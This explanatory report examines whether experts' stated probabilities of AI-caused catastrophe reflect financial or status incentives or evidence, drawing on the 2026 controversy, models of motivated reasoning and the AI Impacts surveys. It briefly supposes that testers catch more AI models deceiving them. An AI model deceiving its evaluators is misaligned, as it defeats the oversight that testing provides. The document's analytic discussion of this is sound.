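# Testing whether AI risk estimates follow incentives or evidence

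## What is the claim that incentives inflate AI risk estimates?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone, and many of them put a probability on that. Critics say the probabilities are high because high estimates bring grants, investors, attention, and laws that hurt competitors. Their claim, which this report calls the incentive-inflation hypothesis, is that money, career or status makes people state higher estimates than their evidence supports. The people who give the estimates say they are following the evidence. On this evidence-driven account, the estimates reflect arguments and observations and would be much the same if nobody gained from them.

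The dispute dates back to at least 2023 and reached national politics in September 2026. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, was calling the affair a "psy op". Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had found that the accounts of "AI doomers" spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes, and that donors who fund them also own part of Anthropic. The conservative site Townhall (2026) added that in 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship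 from a programme of one of these donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### What an AI risk estimate is

An AI risk estimate, informally called P(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has collected several. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has said between 10% and 50%. Two people formerly at OpenAI have also given estimates: Paul Christiano has said "50/50", and Daniel Kokotajlo says about 80%.

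These estimates answer different questions. Christiano was talking about the period shortly after AI systems reach human level, so his figure assumes they will. Kokotajlo's figure is the chance that AI kills everyone. A survey by Grace and colleagues, which Alexander also cites, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and some people could survive disempowerment.

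Nobody can yet check estimates of extinction risk from AI against outcomes. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, anyone can count how many were wet. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% also thinks there is an 80% chance it won't happen, so another year without it is little evidence against the estimate. Many estimates also have no deadline, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen raised a similar objection in a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, asking, "What is the testable hypothesis?" Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* goes further and rejects extinction as the measure, because a nuclear war that killed billions would not count. Since people can't check the estimates, they judge whoever made them, and the argument turns to motives.

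People who estimate AI risk earn their living in different ways. Safety researchers at nonprofits depend on grants, many of them from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the foundation that spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Staff at AI laboratories have salaries and often shares. Most academics in machine learning have neither safety grants nor much equity. Forecasters also give estimates, including "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate on questions that have already been resolved. People move between these groups, which makes it harder to tell which incentives apply to whom.

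### The accusation against companies

Critics often combine two accusations that involve different people and different sources of money. The company accusation is that AI firms warn of danger because the warnings help them sell products or capture regulation, meaning that rules written to restrain the firms end up protecting them. The donor accusation is that researchers in a field funded by donations need the danger to be high, because otherwise the donations would stop.

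Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, argues in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (a Halloween letter in The Batch, probably from 2024) that companies benefit from fear of AI. He says companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some entrepreneurs, he says, have used the danger of their technology to interest investors, since if it could destroy the world "it has to be worth a lot". He adds that fear is an easy way to attract attention, lets a company present its own product as the safe one, and creates customers for anyone who sells help with complying with new laws. The letter doesn't mention philanthropic donors.

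David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, has made the same charge more bluntly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes in an admiring history of his warnings. In May 2025 he had called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate thing to worry about, but objected that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were hyping such worries beyond the evidence. His complaint is about the degree of worry, which affects what would count as a reply to him.

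A related argument comes from the left. By mid-September Musk had joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in urging a slowdown, and *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that talk of extinction spares the companies from answering for data centres and military uses. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe. Her argument is not really about inflated estimates, because it could be true even if every estimate were honest and accurate.

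Other critics think that the companies are both sincere and self-interested. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but that the firms expressing them are commercially vulnerable. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the American laboratories' prices at the time.

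### The accusation against a donor-funded field

Andreessen's 2023 essay contains an early and very plain statement of the donor accusation. He writes that there is now a whole profession of AI safety experts and AI risk researchers: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately." Later that year, in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year's AI panic, the tech culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt advised readers to "follow the money" and traced half a billion dollars to effective altruism organisations. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good, and part of it prioritises preventing human extinction.

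Sacks took up her research in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and also poses "some unprecedented risks", and said that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer when he told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, which the donors don't talk about.

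The poll is weak evidence for the incentive-inflation hypothesis in any case. China and the United States differ in many ways besides donations from Moskovitz. The poll also measures what the public thinks of AI, whereas the hypothesis is about the probabilities that researchers state. Donors could have changed public opinion by paying to publicize honest estimates.

The criticism of grants to journalists has the same gap. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, mostly early in their careers, to work on AI stories inside established newsrooms. One of them wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helps to fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure.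 Tarbell says that it keeps a strict firewall between funders and coverage. Townhall reproduces a post claiming that Moskovitz controls the centre, but Tani describes his foundation as one of several backers. Money also pays for persuasion on the other side. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* (Lorenz and Johnston) links a political fund affiliated with OpenAI and a16z to accounts that mock "doomers".

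People confuse the two accusations partly because some of the same people fund both AI safety work and AI companies. Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the safety movement's most influential donors according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), were also early investors in Anthropic. The overlap may soon grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the AI companies to become rich when their firms go public and to spend some of the money on AI safety politics. A grant-funded researcher would then depend indirectly on an AI company's share price. Even so, a researcher paid by a foundation gains nothing directly from a law that hurts Anthropic's competitors, and evidence that clears one party may have little bearing on the other.

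### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He lists the motives that people attribute to the companies (hype, distraction from present harms, regulatory capture) and calls all of these stories "clearly false". He is a party to the dispute. He supports advocacy for a global pause in AI development, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists his grants programme among Tarbell's funders in 2024. He makes three arguments, none of which depends on his involvement.

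One argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of the respondents, by his account mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. He also cites Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and people who quit laboratories to speak out, some of whom gave up valuable equity.

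He next argues that founders of AI companies were discussing the risk before they started those companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Musk was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in it. Finally, he argues that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

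The dates are strong evidence against the claim that the executives made up the worry to help their companies. They are weaker evidence against Ng and Sacks, who complain of exaggeration. Someone who was sincerely worried in 2013 can still find, once he runs a company, that sounding more worried is to his advantage. "Probably the greatest threat" is also not a numerical probability, so nobody can compare it with a later figure to see whether the estimate went up.

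The post's answer to the donor accusation is even weaker. The experts Alexander calls independent are independent of AI companies, but that doesn't make them independent of safety donors. Christiano left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, and Kokotajlo left to start a nonprofit that warns about AI. Andreessen would put both men in the profession that he says is paid to be doomers. Their testimony cannot show that this profession is unbiased, however much they gave up to join it. The surveyed academics are better witnesses, since most of them presumably do not live on safety grants, and so are Hinton and Bengio, who were already famous. Andreessen accuses the pioneers of vanity instead, quoting John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

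### Three routes from an incentive to a higher average

Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 5% and a researcher says 20%. He may believe 5% but say 20% because the higher number benefits him, which is strategic reporting. Or he may be engaged in motivated reasoning, where he sincerely believes 20% because the belief is useful or comfortable to him, and doesn't notice that he is doing this.

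Selection can raise the average risk estimate among researchers even if nobody lies or changes his mind. Suppose five people think the risk is 5% and five think it is 25%, so their average is 15%. If a donor hires four of those who think it is 25% and one who thinks it is 5%, the average among funded researchers is 21%. Selection also happens without a donor, since people who think a danger is great are more likely to make a career of it. Either kind of selection misleads outsiders who mistake the field's average for the average of everyone competent to judge.

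The critics disagree about which of these is happening, and some describe more than one. Andreessen borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists", who wanted Prohibition because they believed alcohol did harm, and "Bootleggers", who profited from it. His Bootleggers engage in strategic reporting, and he suspects that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread AI panic is one of them. But he also describes believers who have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", and they would be sincere. Ng describes motivated reasoning, in which a person makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives some attention or praise, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, the wish to stay consistent with earlier statements keeps the person going.

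*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, argues that an organisation has no need to edit anyone's copy when "you get to choose which reporters are funded to file in the first ...". Tarbell's stated policy, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, is to choose fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But even without an ideological test, selection can still skew towards people worried about AI if they apply more often.

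Evidence of sincerity therefore proves less than both sides tend to assume. Hubinger's use of "earnestly" and Kokotajlo's readiness to lose his equity are strong evidence against strategic reporting for money. They are much weaker evidence that the approval of colleagues hasn't shaped their beliefs, and no evidence against selection. Some of the harshest critics have already dropped the accusation of lying. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls most doomers "genuinely sincere".

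Some incentives push estimates down. Laboratories discourage their current staff from talking about extinction, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Sacks, who finds the fears overblown, has had deep financial ties to the AI industry, which The Newcomer Podcast discusses in *OF COURSE, Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI* (2025). A biased motive also doesn't make a claim false, as Andreessen, Ng and Townhall all concede while questioning other people's motives.

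## What would incentives predict that evidence would not?

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so a test has to work from the numbers people state. Both sides of the dispute can accept the same description of where one person's number comes from:

*reported log-odds = starting point + evidence + incentive + noise*

The incentive term should be large and positive for people who gain from high estimates if the incentive-inflation hypothesis is correct, and close to zero if the evidence-driven account is correct.

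Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. An estimate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, 20% has −1.39, and 50% has 0. The scale is useful because the same news should move people with different starting estimates by different numbers of percentage points. A Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of the news, which is the probability of the news if AI is going to cause a catastrophe divided by its probability if not. News with a ratio of 2 moves someone at 1% to about 2% and someone at 50% to about 67%, and both changes are 0.69 in log-odds.

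### The four terms

People's starting points, meaning what they thought before the evidence in question arrived, can differ enormously. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a brain scientist who moved into AI alignment, compares two well-known attempts to calculate the risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed the things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe and got above 90%. The gap between 5% and 90% is 5.1 on the log-odds scale, and much of it seems to come from which list each man chose to write.

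The evidence term covers capability news and published arguments, which anyone can read. The equation treats the effect of this evidence as the same for everyone, a simplification that causes most of the problems described below. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* compared people's updates with the Bayesian benchmark and found that they were usually too small, after both good and bad signals. A safety researcher who hardly reacts to a reassuring result may therefore just be slow to change her mind, like most people.

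The psychologist Kunda (1990) defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". In the incentive term, the wish comes from money, career or status. The term is negative for people whose incentives push estimates down, and the essay on AI risk theory adds that people may simply want to look forward to a bright future.

Noise is everything else, such as rounding or the wording of the question, and it can be large. Someone torn between 10% and 20% can shift her log-odds by 0.8 just by picking one round number over the other.

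For the researcher who says 20% when the evidence supports 5%, an incentive term of 1.56 would account for the whole difference, because it multiplies the odds by 4.75. A term of 0.1 would raise an unbiased estimate of 20% to just under 22%. The critics' argument requires a large term. Showing that the term is above zero would settle very little, because hardly anyone would claim that researchers are completely free of bias.

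The incentive term covers both strategic reporting and motivated reasoning. Selection affects which starting points are represented in the group, so it can shift the group's estimates even if the incentive term is zero for every member.

### Five predictions

Suppose a researcher depends on grants from a donor who worries about AI. If incentives strongly affect her risk estimates, five patterns should appear, though each could also have other causes.

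| Comparison | If the incentive term is large | If it is near zero | Routes the test can detect | What else could produce the first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a funding surge | Estimates rise, even without new evidence | Estimates follow the evidence, whatever funding does | All three in the field's average; strategic reporting and motivated reasoning if the same people answer twice | Capability news that alarms researchers and donors at the same time |
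| Before and after a person leaves the field | The estimate falls | The estimate changes only with the news | Strategic reporting quickly, motivated reasoning perhaps slowly | People leave because they have already become less worried |
| Funded and unfunded people of similar views | Funded people give higher estimates | No gap | Strategic reporting and motivated reasoning; selection too if the matching is poor | Funded people know more about the subject, or were more worried to begin with |
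| Alarming and reassuring news of equal strength | Alarming news moves estimates further | Both move them equally far | Mainly motivated reasoning | More trust in the people who report alarming news |
| The same person in public and in private | The public estimate is higher | No gap | Strategic reporting | Different wording, or careless answers when nobody is watching |

If researchers gave the same estimates in private as in public, that would count only against strategic reporting. A researcher whose incentives had led her to sincerely believe the risk is 20% would give that figure in both settings.

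Comparing the risk estimates of funded and unfunded people who hold similar views can hide the effect of funding. If grants also shaped how soon people expect very capable AI and how hard they think it will be to control, matching people on those opinions removes the effect the study was meant to find. Matching on fewer opinions leaves the two groups with different starting points. The safest opinions to match on are those people wrote down before anyone funded them.

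If incentives drive risk estimates, how a person's estimate changes after leaving a job should depend on which job it was. A grant-funded researcher who becomes a dentist loses an incentive to give high estimates, so his estimate should fall. A laboratory employee who resigns may lose an incentive to give low ones, or at least to keep quiet, so her stated estimate should rise. Anyone who groups the two cases together can count a change in either direction as support for the incentive theory.

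The simple equation doesn't predict a lopsided reaction to alarming news. If the incentive adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds, that amount is the same before and after any piece of news, so her reactions look normal. Her reactions become lopsided only if the motive affects how she updates each time news arrives. The economist Michael Thaler has a model of this kind in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020). His motivated reasoner updates as if every real signal came with a second, imaginary one pointing towards what she wants to believe. If she gives the imaginary signal no weight, she updates as a Bayesian would.

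Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 20% reads one alarming report that should double her odds and one reassuring report that should halve them. A Bayesian would end up back at 20%. If a motivated reasoner's imaginary signal multiplies her odds by a further 1.2 with each report, she multiplies them by 2.4 and then by 0.6, and ends up at 26%. After enough balanced news, she would be close to certain of catastrophe. This steady drift is easier to look for than a fixed bias, because a Bayesian should not be able to predict which way her own estimate will move on average.

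### Why unbiased people can look biased

Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, both put the risk from AI at 20%. Ann's evidence supports 5%, but she wants the risk to be high and has come to believe 20%. Ben has no such motive and started out more worried. It seems possible to tell them apart by watching how they react to news.

Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, proved in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021) that, for a standard way of modelling motives, an observer cannot tell whether a person has a motive to reach a particular conclusion or just a different prior. The people in his model want to reach that conclusion but also want to be accurate. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives a formula for their beliefs. The probability that the evidence supports for each possibility is multiplied by e^v, where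 v is how much the person likes believing in that possibility, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood of the new evidence in place of e^v. With two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the motive adds a constant to the log-odds, as a higher prior would.

Ann's motive multiplies her odds by 4.75, so she says 20% when her evidence supports 5%. Ben also says 20%, but his estimate follows his evidence. If alarming news doubles the odds, Ann's evidence supports 9.5% and she says 33%, as does Ben. If reassuring news halves the odds instead, both say 11%. Their stated estimates will match after any sequence of news.

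Little calls someone like Ben a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of someone like Ann. He concludes that comparing how people with different priors (starting beliefs) respond to information has "no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning. A researcher's stubbornness therefore doesn't prove that she is biased, and she can't defend herself by showing that her estimates follow Bayes' rule from some prior, because Ann's do too.

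The proof depends on the motive staying the same. If Ann's grant ends for a reason unrelated to AI, and her motive ends with it, her estimate drops to 5% while Ben's stays at 20%. Funding shocks and departures can therefore show whether an estimate depends on incentives, which reactions to news cannot, at least when the cause of the shock carries no information about AI.

A further difficulty is that two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still reach different estimates, because they trust its source to different degrees. Suppose two people each put the probability of the catastrophe at 20%, and then read an AI company's announcement that its new model has passed a safety test. One thinks the company would announce a pass 90% of the time if the model were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. The other, who is more cynical about companies, puts these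 figures at 90% and 80%. If both treat a dangerous model as a sign of the catastrophe, so that the same ratios apply to their estimates, the trusting reader falls to 8% and the cynic only to 18%.

*Reasoning about climate change* defends this kind of reaction. When a source contradicts much of what a person knows, it can be more reasonable to doubt the source than to throw out everything else. The paper advises accounting for prior beliefs before calling anyone politically biased. But that adjustment can also hide real bias. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models how a wish about one thing distorts beliefs about other things, as when a politician's supporters come to think badly of the newspapers that report on him. A researcher who needs the risk to be high could come to distrust company safety tests in the same way. Adjusting for her distrust would then hide part of her bias,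 but without the adjustment, a study would mistake other researchers' honest distrust for bias.

People can also disagree about how to explain the same piece of news. Suppose testers catch twice as many AI models deceiving them as they did the year before. Either the models have become more deceptive or the testers have become better at catching them. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) studies situations like this, where several explanations fit the same information. A Bayesian gives each explanation a weight and averages over them. Other people pick one explanation, and may switch to another, so a motive could influence which one they pick even when the rest of their reasoning looks sound.

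Seeing the reasoning as well as the conclusion would help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) recommends this for AI systems. In its example, one analyst updates honestly from a strong prior about election irregularities, another selectively looks for support, and both reach the same conclusion. While an AI agent's intermediate steps may be available to inspect, most of a human researcher's are not. Dated notes and drafts would be a start.

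### Why common experiments do not settle it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two popular experimental designs that researchers studying AI risk estimates might be tempted to copy. In an Outcome Switching experiment, people read about a study whose methods are always the same but whose conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. In a Party Cues experiment, people read the same information, but the endorsement comes from either a politically friendly or an unfriendly source. If people prefer the version that suits their politics, the experimenters attribute this to motivated reasoning.

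The inference requires that the switch affect people's judgements only by changing their motivation, a condition statisticians call excludability. Tappin and his colleagues argue that the switch often changes other things that matter. If safety researchers were shown two versions of a study, one finding that an AI model deceives its users and one finding that it doesn't, they would probably rate the methods of the alarming version more highly. But if they already have good reason to expect deception, the reassuring result is more surprising to them, and surprising results are more often mistakes. Similarly, crediting a warning to Geoffrey Hinton rather than an unknown blogger may well make readers feel more loyal to its source, but it also gives them reason to think the source knows more about neural networks.

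Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, show how such results can mislead. They gave Americans information about real ballot propositions. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced how they intended to vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. This could reflect either blind loyalty or trust in the party's judgment, so the experimenters also varied the order of the information. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion in either order, whereas a loyal partisan who sees the endorsement first might interpret the reasons to fit it. The order made no detectable difference, so trust could explain the whole effect of the endorsements.

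In a second experiment, people were assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari suggest, more speculatively, that people who spend their time arguing about politics may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

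This is the best reason in the experimental literature to take the critics seriously, since many safety researchers, like many of the critics, argue about AI risk for a living. It also makes Scott Alexander's dates more interesting, because Dario Amodei had no company to defend in 2013, so he was more like the participants who read the information before they knew their side. But he has known his side while reading everything since then, and even the participants who learned their side after reading moved towards it.

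Another way to detect bias is to work out what an unbiased person would conclude and measure how far people's actual conclusions are from that. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used this method in *Bayesian or biased?* and found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to the Bayesian benchmark, which is mild evidence against the worry that clever people are just better at rationalising. For AI risk, however, nobody can calculate the benchmark, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for the release of a new model.

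In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Thaler asks people factual questions and finds their median guess, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. Since they thought both equally likely, the message should not change how much they trust the source. Thaler found that people trusted the source more when its message suited their politics, on topics including crime, immigration and climate change.

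The method needs a question with a known answer, which rules out questions about extinction. It could work for related questions, such as how many tasks an AI model completed in a test whose results are not yet public. Safety researchers who trusted "more than you think" over "fewer than you think" would show a bias towards alarming answers, though not necessarily one caused by grants. Showing that incentives are responsible requires changing the incentives. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree that experimenters must manipulate motivations, and argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly.

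### How much one observation is worth

Most of the evidence about AI risk estimates comes from events that nobody designed as tests, and it is easy to make too much of them. Suppose that estimates went up in a year when donations to AI safety also went up. Someone who believes in incentive inflation might have given this a probability of 0.6. Someone who believes in the evidence-driven account might have given it 0.5, because AI systems also improved that year and the improvement could have raised both. (All the probabilities in this example are made up.)

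The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A reader who began with even odds between the two accounts should now favour incentives by 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. She has learned almost nothing, even though the critics predicted exactly this observation. She would need thirteen independent observations of this strength to get past 10 to 1, and they wouldn't be independent, since a single burst of capability news can raise estimates, donations, hiring and press coverage together.

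Suppose a major donor loses his fortune in a business unrelated to AI, and his grants stop. Six months later, the anonymous estimates of the researchers he used to fund have fallen from 20% to 10%. Other researchers, who had also said 20% and read the same news but never took his money, still say 20%. Believers in incentive inflation might have given this result a probability of only 0.4, since motives may take longer than six months to fade. If estimates follow evidence, the result would be very strange, and 0.02 seems generous. Even odds would then become 20 to 1 in favor of incentive inflation, or a probability of about 95%.

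The result would be decisive, even though the critics thought it less likely than not, because its probability under the rival account is only 0.02. Without the comparison group, reassuring news might have caused the fall in estimates, and 0.02 would be much too low.

If the estimates do not fall in this way, the evidence-driven account gains only a little support. The critics gave that outcome a probability of 0.6 and their opponents gave it 0.98, so even odds move to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of evidence. If the critics had given the fall a probability of 0.9, its absence would have moved the odds to almost 10 to 1 against them. Their more cautious prediction would also earn them less support if the estimates did fall.

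### Could any result count against the hypothesis?

The obvious objection to the incentive-inflation hypothesis is that it can explain any result. If estimates rise with funding, a proponent can say that researchers are responding to the money. If funding falls and estimates don't, the proponent can say that researchers are trying to alarm donors into returning. Professors without safety grants can be accused of wanting attention, and employees who give up valuable shares of wanting to be heroes. Marc Andreessen's suggestion that famous scientists confess guilt to claim credit has the same problem, because it applies no matter how much the scientist sacrifices.

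Incentive explanations remain flexible even when motives are modeled formally. In Thaler's model, motivated reasoners overreact to news they like. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) instead models motives as weakening the connection between a politician's performance and what voters believe about it. A critic who can choose between these models after seeing the data can explain both a researcher who reacts strongly to every headline and one who ignores them all. The incentive explanation also transfers far too easily to other groups. It would apply to people who study nuclear war or climate change and, with the incentive reversed, to people who sell AI and say that it is safe.

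The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the evidence-driven account, whose supporters can attribute any estimate to an unusual prior. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* says that people who still thought the 2020 American election was rigged, after many courts had thrown out the lawsuits, were acting rationally given "strongly skewed priors". By that standard, almost any belief could count as following the evidence.

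Both sides can fix this by committing themselves in advance. A critic should say whose estimates are too high, which incentive is responsible, how it raises them, and roughly by how much. A safety researcher should say what would change her mind, and how far. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried something similar with political beliefs. They told some people a fact and asked what they believed, and asked others what they would believe if that fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people moved less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when it was unwelcome. Safety researchers could likewise say today what estimate they would give if a safety method passed a particular test. Suppose their estimate is 20% and they say it would fall to 10%. If the method passes, giving 10% would count against motivated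 reasoning, and finding reasons to stay at 20% would count in favour of it, unless they can point to other bad news that arrived in the meantime.

Suppose a critic claims that grants have pushed researchers' estimates of AI risk from 5% to 20%. If so, the estimates of researchers who leave for jobs with no stake in AI risk should drift back towards 5%, apart from any change that the news would have caused anyway. The same should happen to researchers who lose their funding for unrelated reasons, once they stop hoping for another safety grant. The claim would be false if most of these researchers still said about 20% several years later, in anonymous answers, and comparable people who had never taken the money said the same. The critic could still argue for an incentive term of 0.1, but the difference between 20% and 22% is too small to matter to this dispute.

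None of those results would refute a critic who argues that AI safety attracts people who were already worried. Estimates collected before anyone joined the field would count against that claim if they showed that people who later went to work in AI safety were no more worried than equally well-informed people who did something else.

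## How have estimates moved in response to capability news?

The longest series of AI risk estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish on machine learning, most of whom have no safety grants to lose. The questions hardly changed between the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Comparing those rounds therefore gives a rough idea of how capability news affects estimates when that financial incentive is mostly absent.

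### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's team sends the surveys to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the third added four more venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the wider pool made no notable difference to opinions. The fourth round went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026, when the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported them.

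| Round | Venues | Replies (response rate) | Median AI risk estimate | Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (10%) | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 risk figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The later figures come from what AI Impacts treats as its general question, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, from 1,321 people. In 2024 the mean was 18.3%.

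The doubling of the median makes the change between those two rounds look larger than it was. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. In 2024, 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave at least 10%. If two people in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%. The mean answer to the general question rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

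The wording of the question affects the estimates about as much as the year does. Each respondent sees one of three versions at random: the general question, one about humans failing to control advanced AI, and one limited to the next 100 years. In 2023 the version about control had a median of 10% and the other two had medians of 5%, a difference as large as the change in the median over the next fourteen months of news. Yet a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind.

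The dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The other half gave the probability for fixed years. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating every *occupation*, the 50% point was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Grace and her colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

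### Is the survey biased?

Critics object that AI Impacts has had funding from Open Philanthropy, which might like to see high risk estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder. She adds that much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents $50 each, so that people reply even if they don't care about the topic. She says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it as a favour to the donor.

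The first part of this reply is weak. If the money is easy to find because donors worry about AI, that is more or less the critics' complaint. The second part is better because respondents get the same $50 whatever they answer. A funder could therefore influence the results only through the invitations, the questions or the analysis, and AI Impacts has published the questions.

A more serious possibility is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the general question was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the difference.

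Grace has several answers to the objection that people already worried about AI skewed the results. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who start the survey finish it, so few can be quitting because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, respondents who had thought about those impacts little or hardly at all also gave a median answer of 5%. This is strong evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the 2023 median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

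Selection could also push the numbers the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The 2024 round probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. It isn't obvious whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

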